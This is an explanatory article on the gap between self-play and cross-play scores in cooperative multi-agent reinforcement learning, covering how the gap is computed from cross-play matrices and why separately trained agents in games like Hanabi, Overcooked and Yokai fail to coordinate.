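# The gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a measure of overfitting to training partners

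## What self-play and cross-play are

Researchers use the gap between self-play and cross-play scores to judge whether agents, programs that learn a task by trial and error, can cooperate with capable strangers or only with the partners they trained with. They train a team on a cooperative task several times, each time from a different random start. They then compare how well agents score with their own training partners (self-play) and with agents from other training runs (cross-play). A large drop in cross-play is a sign of overfitting, roughly as the word is used elsewhere in machine learning. The agents have adapted to the conditions of their training, here the habits of one particular partner, and do worse when those conditions change.

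### The lever game

A simple example comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without knowing what the other will do. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

When two agents practise this game together, they settle on one lever, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. A second pair trained from scratch also scores 1 every time, but probably on a different lever, because the fourth is no better than the rest. If one agent from each pair then plays with the other, they match either always or never, depending on which lever each learned to choose. Averaged over many such pairings, agents from different pairs match one time in ten. An agent therefore scores 1 with its training partner and an average of 0.1 with equally good agents it didn't train with, a gap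 of 0.9.

Hu and colleagues then change one lever so that a match on it scores 0.9 instead of 1. A method that maximises the score of a pair that trains together will never choose this lever. Each pair settles on one of the nine levers that still score 1, so agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is unique. An agent that reasons that it and a stranger have no way to pick the same lever out of nine identical ones will choose the 0.9 lever, and it will score 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way. Such agents have no gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. Compared with agents trained to maximise their own pair's score, they score 0.1 lower in self-play and about 0.79 higher in cross-play.

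When Hu and colleagues tested this second game with 30 training runs per method, ordinary self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed with agents from other runs. Other-play, which trains each agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, produced agents that scored 0.9 in both cases.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example, in which two robots are heading towards each other. Each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots that trained together learn to swerve to matching sides, but which side is random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. Slowing down is something like the 0.9 lever, since it is a bit worse for robots that trained together but much safer with an unfamiliar partner.

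### The basic terms

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. In the lever game there is nothing to observe, so a policy is a probability for each lever. In a card game, a policy has to cover every sequence of deals and moves the agent might see. The return is the total reward from one play of the game, though some researchers discount later rewards, counting them slightly less. Since most games involve chance, scores are average returns over many plays.

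In a training run, a program trains one team from start to finish. Runs of the same program differ only in the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, such as the starting values of a neural network or the moves an agent tries while exploring. Researchers often call the whole run a "seed", so "ten seeds" usually means ten separately trained teams.

A convention is a way of acting or signalling that works only if the partner follows it too. Pulling the fourth lever and driving on the left are both conventions. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) caution that the word is a convenience when applied to learned policies. The agents they examined had no explicit list of rules, but an observer can describe their behaviour as if they had one.

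"Self-play" has two meanings. As a training method, it means that an agent improves by playing repeatedly with copies of itself or with a fixed set of partners who learn alongside it. As a score, it means the average return of agents playing with the partners they were trained with, whatever the training method was. The method has worked very well in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker. These games can have several equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), but Bard and colleagues point out that the equilibria are interchangeable, so the players can take their strategies from different equilibria without either losing anything. In cooperative games, equilibria are not always interchangeable. In the ten-lever game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the same lever, whichever lever it is, but they score nothing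 if they choose different ones.

The cross-play score is the average return of teams whose members come from different training runs. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score, and Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) call it the SP-XP gap in *OvercookedV2*. In most published work the runs differ only in their seeds, a version that Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) call inter-seed cross-play in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Agents can also come from different implementations of a method, or from different methods. The seats in a game may differ, since one player may move first or stand nearer the stove, so Chirra and colleagues' definition averages over all assignments of runs to seats.

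### The formal setting

Nearly all of this research describes its tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). At each step the environment is in some state, and each agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of that state. The agents act, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the agents' actions. All agents then receive the same reward. "Decentralised" means that each agent must choose its actions using only its own history of observations and actions.

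Two features of this setting matter for the gap. The agents share a reward, so none has a motive to cheat, and a poor score has to come from a lack of skill or coordination. Each agent may also see only part of the state, so it often has to treat its partner's actions as evidence about what it cannot see, which leaves a lot of room for conventions to develop.

Chirra and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a function that takes a Dec-POMDP and returns a probability distribution over joint policies. A joint policy consists of one policy for each seat, and each training run draws one joint policy from the distribution. The self-play score measures how well each joint policy performs on its own, while the cross-play score measures how well policies from different runs perform together.

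### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

The goal of zero-shot coordination is for agents trained separately with the same agreed method to cooperate well the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues ask what learning method several firms should agree to use if their self-driving cars will meet on the road in situations nobody has foreseen and cannot be trained together. Treutlein and colleagues describe the corresponding test. Each player trains a whole team with the agreed algorithm and keeps only one member, and the remaining agents then play one game together.

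The players are not allowed to agree on the answer itself. Agreeing to pull the third lever from the left would solve the lever game but would not help in the next one. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that the players have no common labels for actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an optimal algorithm under this assumption still has to break ties by an arbitrary rule that everyone adopts in advance, which is what the ban on labels was meant to exclude. They suggested a different, informal condition, under which designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm but no seeds, parameters or code. Inter-seed cross-play is a lenient test by that standard because every run uses identical code. Researchers use it anyway because it takes few resources, and because a method whose own runs cannot work together is unlikely to do better with other programs, let alone with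 people. Chirra and colleagues call a high inter-seed score necessary but not sufficient.

Ad hoc teamwork is an older, superficially similar problem, faced for example by strangers who play football on the same team. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged the field to build an agent that can cooperate with many types of unfamiliar teammate without a strategy worked out beforehand. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions behind the problem: the agent could not coordinate with its teammates before the task, it cannot change their policies, and they all share an objective, though some may also have goals of their own.

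Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have the same reward. That is accurate about rewards, but who the partners are matters more for the gap. An ad hoc agent has to work with whatever teammates it gets, which may play very badly with strangers, while a zero-shot agent can count on partners whose designers also prepared them for strangers. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate the difference with the lever game. Among zero-shot partners, the right choice is the lever with a reward of 0.9. Partners from ordinary self-play, however, are each fixed on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, so none of them will pull the 0.9 lever. The agent can then do no better than choose among the nine and match one time in nine.

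Hu and colleagues add that an ad hoc agent usually learns about its teammates as it plays, whereas in pure zero-shot coordination an agent has no time to update its policy after training. This second difference has become less sharp because Gessler and colleagues have built tasks that agents can solve only by working out a convention during the game.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Most of the evidence about the gap comes from three games. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5 in every colour, and the team tries to build one stack per colour from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match. It costs one of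 eight tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding or by completing a stack. Playing a card that does not come next on its stack costs one of three lives. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, so 25 at most, and the published rules give it zero if it loses all three lives. (Some researchers let the team keep its points in that case, as Hu and colleagues did in their games with people, so averages from different papers are not always comparable.)

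Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore give hints meanings beyond their literal content, and separately trained agents settle on different meanings. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted a certain colour to get its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

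*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted its Overcooked environment from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with what is in front of it, and a game in these experiments lasts 400 steps. The five original kitchens are Cramped Room, where the main difficulty is not bumping into each other; Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a dish alone; Counter Circuit, where it helps to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around; Asymmetric Advantages; and Coordination Ring. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they may not need to communicate. Gessler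 and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to change this by restricting the field of view, varying the recipes, and hiding some information from some cooks.

Yokai is the newest of the three tests. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) turned the board game into a benchmark in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, after the best methods had come close to perfect inter-seed scores in Hanabi. Sixteen cards in four colours lie face down (a smaller version has nine cards in three colours), and the players have to rearrange them until each colour forms one connected group. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns up a hint card or places a face-up hint card on one of the coloured cards. A hint card can show several colours, and a player may place it on a card whose colour it does not show. Nobody may look at or move a card once it carries a hint.

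A player may end the game instead of taking a turn. If the groups are complete, the team scores 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one face up but not placed, and 1 for each correctly placed one, minus 1 for each incorrectly placed one. If the groups are incomplete, the score is negative. Most of the available points therefore come from stopping early, and to do that a player has to rely on what its partner's moves implied about cards it has never seen.

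After ordinary self-play training, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores varies widely across these games. The table gives average scores for agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or its multi-agent form, IPPO. The Overcooked scores are from Gessler and colleagues. The other scores are from Chirra and colleagues, who took the Yokai scores from Ruhdorfer and colleagues.

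| Game | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, two players | 24.53 | 15.63 | 8.90 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |

Each soup is worth 20 points, so the Counter Circuit agents deliver about eight soups with the partners they trained with and about three with unfamiliar ones. The same training method produces almost no gap in Cramped Room. Chirra and colleagues got better results in the same version of Yokai by having OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra write policies as program code, which scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play. Each gap is measured in its own game's points, so the gaps of 104 in Counter Circuit and 8.90 in Hanabi cannot be compared directly.

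## How the gap is computed from a matrix of pairings

Average scores such as 24.53 and 15.63 for Hanabi come from a cross-play matrix, a table with one cell for every pairing of training runs. For a two-player game, researchers train S runs of the same program, each of which produces a policy for the first seat and a policy for the second. They have the first-seat policy from run i play many games with the second-seat policy from run j, then enter the average return in row i and column j. Policies from the same run trained together, so the diagonal of the matrix holds the self-play scores and all the other cells hold cross-play scores.

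Let M(i, j) be the average return in row i and column j. The definitions that Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) give in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* then come to:

- SP = [M(1, 1) + M(2, 2) + … + M(S, S)] / S
- XP = [sum of M(i, j) over all cells with i ≠ j] / [S(S − 1)]
- gap = SP − XP

Each pair of different runs fills two cells of the matrix, because either run can take the first seat. Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score of a pair as the mean of the two scores, so runs that score 6 in one seating and 2 in the other have a cross-play score of 4. The formula for XP already includes both seatings. Filling only the half of the matrix above the diagonal saves time but tests each pair in only one seating, which could change the result if the seats differ.

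The cross-play average must exclude the diagonal. Including it would shrink the gap by a fraction 1/S, which is a quarter with four runs and a tenth with ten.

Each cell needs enough games to average out the luck of the deal. Chirra and colleagues had each language model write six policies, giving 6 diagonal cells and 30 others, and ran 1,024 games per cell. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, averaged over 5,000 games. In Hanabi, 5,000 games took their program about a quarter of a second, while training a single two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor. Because training takes so much longer than playing, the number of runs usually limits the precision of the gap. All cells have to use the same scoring rules and the same way of turning a policy into moves (always the most probable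 action, or a random draw).

### An example with four runs

Suppose a two-player game allows two equally good conventions, A and B. Runs 1 and 2 settle on A, and runs 3 and 4 settle on B. Two agents with the same convention score 20, and two with different conventions score 4. The rows of the matrix show which run supplies the first player, and the columns show which run supplies the second.

| | Run 1 (A) | Run 2 (A) | Run 3 (B) | Run 4 (B) |
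|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (A) | **20** | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Run 2 (A) | 20 | **20** | 4 | 4 |
| Run 3 (B) | 4 | 4 | **20** | 20 |
| Run 4 (B) | 4 | 4 | 20 | **20** |

The diagonal cells all contain 20, so SP is 20. Of the 12 other cells, four contain 20 and eight contain 4. They add up to 112, so XP is 112/12, or 9.33, and the gap is 10.67. The proportional loss is the gap divided by the self-play score, 10.67/20, so on average an agent loses about 53% of its score when it moves from its training partner to an agent from another run. Another four runs might split three to one, which would give a gap of 8.

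No pair in this example scores close to 9.33. A third of the cross-play pairings work perfectly and the rest go badly, which is clear from the matrix but not from the average. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) contains a real matrix like this one. Its runs fell into clusters. Agents from different runs in the same cluster scored almost as well together as they did with their own partners, while agents from different clusters scored close to zero together. Such clusters are easy to see only if the table places runs with the same convention next to each other.

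The matrix also shows whether some runs are simply weaker than others. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) paired five runs of Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that they scored about as well with each other as with themselves. The run with the lowest self-play score did better with any of the other four than with a copy of itself, presumably because the others were better players. The gap can differ greatly between training methods, even in the same game. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) cites independently trained agents that scored 20 to 22 in self-play and 0 to 5 with one another.

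A weak run has more influence on XP than on SP. With five runs, it affects one of the five diagonal cells but eight of the 20 off-diagonal cells. Hu and colleagues also reported an XP average that leaves out the worst run, to show how much of a low score comes from it.

### The origin in joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, calling it joint policy correlation. They were concerned that in independent reinforcement learning, where each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, agents would overfit to the particular policies around them. To measure this, they repeated the same experiment several times, changing only the seed, and paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run. Each cell of their matrix is the sum of the two players'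 rewards, averaged over 100 episodes (plays of the game). They calculated the proportional loss from the averages on and off the diagonal.

The agents moved around small grid worlds and saw only 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, a player who hits the other twice with a light beam scores a point and sends the other back to a starting position. In gathering, players collect apples for a point each and cannot tag each other. In pathfind, both players score when both have reached their destinations.

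Lanctot and colleagues compared independent learning with their own method, deep cognitive hierarchies, which trains each agent against a mixture of partners. The method builds policies in levels, starting from random play at level 0. At each higher level, an agent learns against policies drawn from the other player's collection at that level and below. The finished agent also plays a mixture of its own policies from all levels. The main experiments used ten levels.

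| Game and map | Independent: SP | XP | Loss | Mixture: SP | XP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

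(The losses that the paper prints for small3 do not match the averages beside them, which give 60.7% and 13.1%. The other rows agree, apart from rounding.)

On small2, the smallest laser tag map, players can see nearly everything, yet independent learners lost a third of their combined score when paired with a player from another run. On small4, the largest, they lost almost three quarters. Lanctot and colleagues connect the larger loss with how much of the map is out of sight. This fits the idea that an agent relies more on habits learned with its partner when it sees less, though three maps are limited evidence of a trend.

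The loss was close to zero in gathering and pathfind, two games that Lanctot and colleagues presume do not require coordination. Pairing agents from different runs therefore does not automatically produce a gap.

Training against a mixture reduced the loss on all three laser tag maps, mainly by improving play with unfamiliar partners. On small2, the cross-play score rose by 6.60 and the self-play score fell by 2.24. On small4, cross-play rose by 10.19 and self-play fell by 1.43, while on small3 both scores rose. Most of the benefit on small4 came from the first few levels, since the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. On Pathfind, the loss went below zero, but both scores were about 15 to 19 points lower than with independent learning, so the agents did worse with both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

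Laser tag scores are harder to interpret than Hanabi scores because laser tag is not purely cooperative. A player gains points by tagging the other, who loses time but no points. Two players who score 15 each have a total of 30. If one of them meets a stranger and wins 20 to 0, the total falls to 20 even though that player has done better. The total does not distinguish this from a case where both players do worse. For games in which the players' rewards differ, Lanctot and colleagues propose a separate matrix and a separate loss for each player. They see no obvious way to combine the losses into one number.

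Three years later, Hu and colleagues used the same kind of matrix for Hanabi and called the procedure cross-play. A single matrix is enough because all players in Hanabi share one score. Hu and colleagues reported the self-play and cross-play averages side by side instead of a proportional loss. Wolski and colleagues use the difference between the two averages.

### Teams of three or more

With more than two players, the average over two seatings becomes an average over every way of assigning runs to seats. Forkel and colleagues define the cross-play score of n runs as

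XP(run 1, …, run n) = average of J over all n! assignments of the runs to the n seats,

where J is the expected return of the team and each run supplies one player. Three runs can sit in 6 orders and five runs in 120. The overall score is the average over every choice of n different runs, so the researchers need at least as many runs as there are seats. Forkel and colleagues trained four runs for Hanabi with two, three or four players, and five for the five-player game.

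A mixed team of three can contain agents from three different runs, or two from one run and one from another. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes both kinds for three-player Hanabi, where agents trained with Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The general definition from Lanctot and colleagues includes every combination except those drawn entirely from one run, which gives dⁿ − d combinations for d runs and n seats. For five runs and four seats, that is 620 combinations, only 120 of which use four different runs. Because the number grows quickly, they suggest testing a random sample when n is large.

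*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) mixes agents from only two runs at a time. For a team of M agents, they take N from one run and M − N from the other, try every N from 1 to M − 1, and play 128 episodes for each. A five-agent team therefore needs four mixtures, or 512 episodes, per pair of runs.

This choice can change the gap considerably. Suppose the game in the earlier example had a third seat, and a team of agents from the four runs scored 20 if all three shared a convention and 4 otherwise. SP would still be 20. Any three different runs include both conventions, so teams of three different runs would always score 4, giving a gap of 16. If each team instead combined exactly two runs, a third of the pairs of runs would agree, so XP would be 9.33 and the gap 10.67, as in the two-player game. Averaging over every team with at least two different runs would give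 an XP of 7.2 and a gap of 12.8. The agents are the same in all three cases, so a gap for a larger team means little unless the researchers report how they formed the teams.

Gaps from teams of different sizes are also hard to compare. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with only a small reward for keeping their actions random. These agents scored above 24 in self-play whatever the number of players, but their cross-play score was 15.45 with two players, 3.57 with three and about 0.3 with four or five. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the agents in larger teams were more overfitted, because more runs have to match. If each run settles on one of two conventions at random, two runs match half the time, three runs a quarter of the time and five runs only one time in 16. One solution is to vary the number of strangers and report each result separately, as *Towards Zero-Shot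 Coordination between Teams of Agents* (2025) does for Overcooked teams of two, three and five.

### The difference and the proportional loss

The plain difference between the self-play and cross-play scores is measured in the game's points. It can be used to compare training methods on one game, as long as the scoring rules, game length and team size stay the same. It means little across games, because multiplying every reward by ten would make the gap ten times as large even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

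The proportional loss, (SP − XP)/SP, does not change when the designer multiplies all rewards by a constant. For the PPO agents in the previous section, it is about 1% in Cramped Room, 36% in Hanabi and 64% in Counter Circuit. These figures are at least roughly comparable because a score of zero in each case means that the team achieved nothing that counts.

The proportional loss does depend on where zero is on the scoring scale. If the designer of the four-run game gave every team 20 extra points for taking part, SP would rise to 40 and XP to 29.33. The teams would play as before and the gap would still be 10.67, but the proportional loss would fall from 53% to 27%.

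If scores can be negative, the ratio no longer makes sense as a share of the self-play score. Forkel and colleagues discuss a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and sends one of two signals, and the other player guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Two runs in which the signals have opposite meanings score 10 in self-play and −10 with each other, which is a loss of 200%. In another of their games, the scores are 2 and −2, so the loss is again 200%, although the gap is 4 instead of 20.

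The ratio can have the wrong sign when scores are negative. If agents score −5 with their own partners and −10 with others, the formula gives a loss of −100%, as if they did better with strangers. When the self-play score is close to zero, a small error in it can change the result greatly, and scores of 0.1 and −0.9 give a loss of 1,000%. At zero, the ratio is undefined. Lanctot and colleagues restricted their basic version to games without negative rewards. Their general version allows any rewards but keeps the same division, so it has the same problems. Yokai scores can also be negative, so the 79% loss calculated from the scores of 7.5 and 1.6 in the previous section is not comparable with the 36% for Hanabi.

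Another option is to put every game on a scale from 0 to 1 before taking the difference. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) rescales the scores in each of five kitchens, with the highest reward obtained there set to 1, and then averages across kitchens. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, has a separate upper bound for each teammate and raises it whenever a new pairing beats the old record. (The diagonal of its matrices does not show self-play. It shows how well each teammate does with a policy trained specifically to partner it.)

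When the bounds come from observed scores, adding a new method can change the normalized results of other methods. If the rules of a game fix the lowest and highest possible scores, researchers can use those instead. Hanabi scores run from 0 to 25, so a gap of 8.90 points always normalizes to 0.36.

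## Why agents trained apart fail to coordinate

Agents from separate runs can lose points when paired for several reasons, which the gap combines into a single number. The best understood is symmetry breaking, where each run arbitrarily settles on one of several equivalent conventions. Forkel and colleagues illustrate it with a small game. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and the table gives their shared score.

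| | Partner: action 1 | Partner: action 2 | Partner: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together can reach the maximum score of 2 by both always choosing action 1 or both always choosing action 2. Nothing in the game favours either action, so in a large population about half the agents will have learned each. Two agents that learned the same action score 2 together, and two that learned different actions score −2, so the cross-play average is 0 and the gap is 2. Action 3 scores 1 with any partner, so agents that always chose it would score one point less in self-play and one point more in cross-play.

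Two agents that train together can drift away from the safe action, action 3, which always earns 1. If the partner chooses action 1 with probability p and action 2 with probability q, action 1 earns 1 + p − 3q on average, so it is better than action 3 when p > 3q. Agents that are still exploring can pass that threshold by chance. Each then has reason to choose action 1 more often, which gives the other a stronger reason to do the same. With another seed, the same process can lead both to action 2.

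### What counts as a symmetry

Hu and colleagues defined symmetries for this purpose, and Forkel and colleagues extended the definition to games where the legal actions depend on the state. A symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of the states, of each player's actions and of each player's observations. For all states s and s′ and all joint actions a, it must satisfy:

- b(φ(s)) = b(s), where b(s) is the probability that the game starts in s
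- T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a), where T is the probability of moving from s to s′ after a
- R(φ(s′), φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s′, s, a), where R is the reward
- U(φ(s)) = φ(U(s)), where U gives the players' observations
- A(φ(s)) = φ(A(s)), where A gives the legal actions

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game the same. Treutlein and colleagues call it an automorphism. In the three-action game, the only symmetry besides keeping every label as it is swaps actions 1 and 2. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours is a symmetry, so there are 120 colour symmetries. Hu and colleagues also give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the centre. Mirroring the room from left to right changes nothing as long as the robot's "left" and "right" moves are swapped too.

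A symmetry φ also turns a policy π into another policy, φ(π), which takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) with the same probability as π takes a after τ. If both players' policies change in this way, their joint score stays the same, so π and φ(π) have equal self-play scores. If only one player's policy changes, the score can drop sharply. This can happen when agents from two training runs play together after the runs have broken a symmetry in different ways.

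### The cat/dog game

The same problem arises with the meaning of signals, as in the earlier game where one player signals to another whether a pet is a cat or a dog. The full game, from *Off-Belief Learning*, also offers safer choices. In Forkel and colleagues' version, Alice sees the pet and has four options. She can bail out, which ends the game with 1 point, give up 3 points to let Bob see the pet, or signal by turning a light on or turning it off, neither of which loses points. If she doesn't bail out, Bob then either guesses the pet, which scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 1 point.

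Alice can tell Bob which animal the pet is by using the light, which takes the fewest points from their score. A pair that trained together scores 10 this way, but players from runs that gave the light opposite meanings score −10. In a large population split equally between the two conventions, cross-play averages 0, which is 10 below the self-play score. If Alice instead gives up points to show Bob the pet, they score 7, and this works with any Bob who guesses the animal he sees.

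The symmetry in this game swaps "cat" and "dog" in what Alice sees, in what Bob sees after a reveal, and in Bob's guesses. It doesn't change the light, so "on means cat" becomes "on means dog". For a policy to stay the same under this swap, Alice has to use the light identically for both animals, so Bob learns nothing from it. The best such policy is for Alice to reveal the pet. In the original version, where revealing the pet reduced the reward by 5, self-play agents split into two incompatible groups.

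More capable players would face the same difficulty. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which tests language models on the game, points out that independent agents cannot agree on a signal within one round if they have not communicated before. It therefore adds a ten-round version to give partners time to form a convention.

### States the agent has never visited

Gessler and colleagues distinguish incompatible conventions from two other causes of a gap: policies that work well but are brittle, and weak training runs. They demonstrate brittleness with a variant of the cat/dog game in which Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one that lights up for a cat and one for a dog. Bob can identify the pet whichever button she chooses, so the pair doesn't need a convention. Yet when they trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents succeeded with their own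 partners and failed with others, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly in every pairing.

Gessler and colleagues suspected that much of the gap in the original Overcooked kitchens arose because agents faced states they had never learned to handle. A partner from another run may, for example, take a slightly different route or leave a dish on an unusual counter. To test this explanation, they trained ten agents per kitchen in ordinary self-play and another ten from more varied starting states. They had the second group's agents all play with one another, saved every tenth state, and then trained each agent in self-play from states drawn from this collection. They repeated the process ten times without increasing the total amount of training.

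| Kitchen | Ordinary: SP | XP | Gap | Varied starts: SP | XP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.) The other two kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, had almost no gap under either method. Gessler and colleagues think this is because those kitchens have few high-scoring strategies. Separate training runs sometimes produce compatible agents without special measures. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested driving policies from five seeds and found that they succeeded about as often with one another as in self-play.

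Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap in Overcooked. That is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where the varied starts removed 53 of the 61 points. They removed 60 of 104 in Counter Circuit and only 47 of 118 in Coordination Ring, although part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring exists because a few runs found better strategies and raised the self-play average. The varied starts also eliminated complete failures in all three kitchens. One weakness of the experiment is that all the runs in the second group drew their starting states from a common collection, which may have made them more alike even though they never trained with each other.

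The same method helped much less in some of the new kitchens of OvercookedV2. In Grounded Coordination Ring, only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can press a button to show it to the other, but pressing it loses points, so self-play agents use private signals instead, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Wrong deliveries also lose points, so scores can be negative. Ordinary agents scored 164 in self-play and −12 in cross-play, and agents trained with varied starts scored 165 and −16. In another new kitchen, Demo Cook Simple, the cook who knows the recipe shows it through the ingredient it puts in the pot. There, varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, probably because an ingredient in the pot is part of the recipe, while agents can give an ingredient on the counter any meaning.

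### Memory, missing skills and weak runs

An agent's network can also affect how specialised its signals become. Forkel and colleagues trained 40 two-player Hanabi policies with memory and 40 without, using ten settings of the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards random actions. The policies without memory needed much higher settings to become compatible with one another. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent that remembers only its latest observation has to understand its partner from a single move, so the pair comes to rely on very specialised conventions. This is plausible, but the two kinds of network also differed in other ways, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

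Larger networks do not necessarily help agents coordinate with partners from other training runs. Hu and colleagues used Other-Play to train Hanabi agents, all with memory, and those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across runs. With more complex networks, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell, but Hu and colleagues trained each network design only three times.

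Agents may also fail with a new partner because their training partner did part of the job. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, attribute part of the problem to this free-riding. *PopGen* (2026) describes Overcooked agents that rarely had to fetch onions in training and then did not fetch them with new partners.

Finally, a run may play badly because its training was unstable or stopped improving too early. This can produce a gap even if no conventions clash. Suppose four of five runs score 20 with themselves and each other, and the fifth scores 0 with every run, including itself. The self-play average is then 16 and the cross-play average is 12, a gap of 4.

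A training run that does badly in cross-play can still produce a strong agent. In one group of 12 Hanabi agents, Hu and colleagues reported a cross-play average of 17.65, or 21.09 without the worst agent. These averages imply that the worst agent scored only about half a point per game with the other 11. Yet the group averaged 24.09 in self-play with a standard error of only 0.03, so even that agent must have played well with its own partner.

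### Telling the causes apart

The cross-play matrix is the first place to look for weak runs and for clusters that share a convention, and *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses it to identify conventions. But a score cannot show why two policies are incompatible. In the button game, agents that had learned different buttons would appear to have different conventions, even though no convention was involved.

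Hu and colleagues used 1,000 self-play games per agent to tabulate how often each Hanabi agent responded to each of its partner's possible moves with each of its own. They then compared the tables for the agent that did best in cross-play and its worst partner. The tables showed the mismatch mentioned earlier, in which a colour hint meant "discard" to one agent and "play" to the other.

The tables also show conventions that break no colour symmetry. One agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Reshuffling the colours leaves that rule unchanged, but a partner from another run has no way to infer it. So symmetry breaking is only one source of incompatible conventions. However, the tables average over all situations and account for only the partner's last move, so two agents' tables may differ partly because the agents tend to get into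 different situations.

Tests from unfamiliar starting states can identify brittle policies more directly. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, placed Overcooked agents in situations where the right action was obvious to a person, and ran each test 50 times. They used three kinds of test:

- In a state test, the right action hardly depends on the partner. If a finished soup is standing on a counter, for example, the agent should deliver it.
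- In a partner test, the agent has to take account of what the other cook is doing, for instance by moving out of the way.
- In a memory test, it has to notice over time that its partner is standing still or acting at random, and take over the work.

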